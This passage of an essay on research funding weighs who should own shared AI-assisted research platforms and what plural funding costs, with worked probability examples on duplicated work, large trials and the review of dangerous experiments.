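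A donor who gives yearly can influence the recipient by threatening to stop, but an endowment removes that threat. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute got most of its wealth by selling Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985, so no company can now threaten to stop funding it. At a 4% annual payout, however, a donor has to give $25 million at once to provide $1 million a year, which helps explain why companies prefer yearly gifts.

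The same issue arises for the places where scientists work together. Seskir imagines shared online environments, called Collaborative Debating Models, in which researchers and AI agents pursue questions and keep an up-to-date account of their field. Each would resemble a journal combined with an encyclopedia. Seskir compares four possible owners for them.

| Owner | Who would steer the research | Main danger |
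|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Editors, on terms the publisher sets | Researchers cannot take their accumulated work elsewhere |
| Learned society or university | Editors and members | Contributors have little say if the institution appoints all the editors |
| Public funder | Editors the community chooses, with the agency answerable for the money | The agency supports only its current programmes |
| AI company | The company | Work that shows off its models gets the most support |

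Seskir considers an AI company the least attractive owner, but would let any of the other owners buy AI services from one. The contract should let researchers export their work in a usable form and continue with another supplier, and the institution should employ people who can manage the move. This arrangement would do well on the test of withdrawal. The proposal is a thought experiment, though, and Seskir expects famous researchers to dominate these places as they dominate journals. Most people who could propose a question might still find that nobody took it up.

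Universities also influence the choice of questions through hiring and promotion. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, March 2026) recommends that mathematicians protect their intellectual autonomy and build infrastructure designed for academic needs. Harvard CMSA recommends changes in academic rewards, which would also help. If departments gave credit for opening new research directions, it would be safer to work on a question that no company has made a priority.

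The participants in Harvard's October summit also want mathematicians to keep ways of contributing that don't depend on AI tools and that no supplier could take away. They suggest shared resources for large collaborations, and flexible leave so that people can move between universities and companies. Another idea is that departments may consider accepting research statements that don't mention future plans. This would spare young mathematicians from defending a question that a model might answer before the interview, but departments would lose a chance to reward a good choice of question.

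### What plurality costs

Independent funders sometimes pay for the same work twice. In the five-panel example, an unusual question that gets any support has only 1.2 backers on average, so little work is duplicated. A fashionable question with an 80% chance at each panel would average four. Some of that repetition is a useful check on results, and a public register of awards would help prevent the rest. Panels could see what others had funded without having to agree on how to rank new proposals.

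Large projects are harder to fund under this arrangement. Suppose the parasitologist's question needs a clinical trial so expensive that three of the five panels have to share the cost. If each panel still has a 10% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least three agree is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single panel that could pay for the whole trial. Dividing the money among five panels therefore cuts the trial's chance of funding by more than nine-tenths, even though it quadruples the chance for a cheap question. Funders also need time to negotiate with each other.

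When a research resource can't be built in pieces, the best way to keep priorities plural is to make a single decision to build it and let many people decide how to use it. One government programme launched the Landsat satellites, and thousands of researchers then chose which places to study. Similarly, the EU and host countries buy supercomputers together and divide the time on them. This approach works less well for a clinical trial, which answers only one question. A large trial of an unprofitable drug probably needs at least one funder with a big budget and a duty to consider neglected diseases.

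Plurality also makes dangerous research harder to stop. If each of five panels has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous experiment by mistake, the chance that at least one approves it is 41%. Portable credits create a similar risk, because someone refused by one supplier for a good reason can try another.

Governments can reduce this risk by judging safety separately from merit. Many funders would choose the questions, and one safety body would review the few kinds of experiment that could cause a disaster, whoever paid for them. If it caught 90% of the dangerous ones, the 41% would fall to about 4%. But such a body could become the single point of control that plural funding is supposed to avoid, and it would often review the work of parasitologists, whose ordinary experiments can look dangerous. It would therefore need a short list of grounds for refusal, deadlines, written reasons and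 an appeal. It would also have to cover companies' own laboratories.
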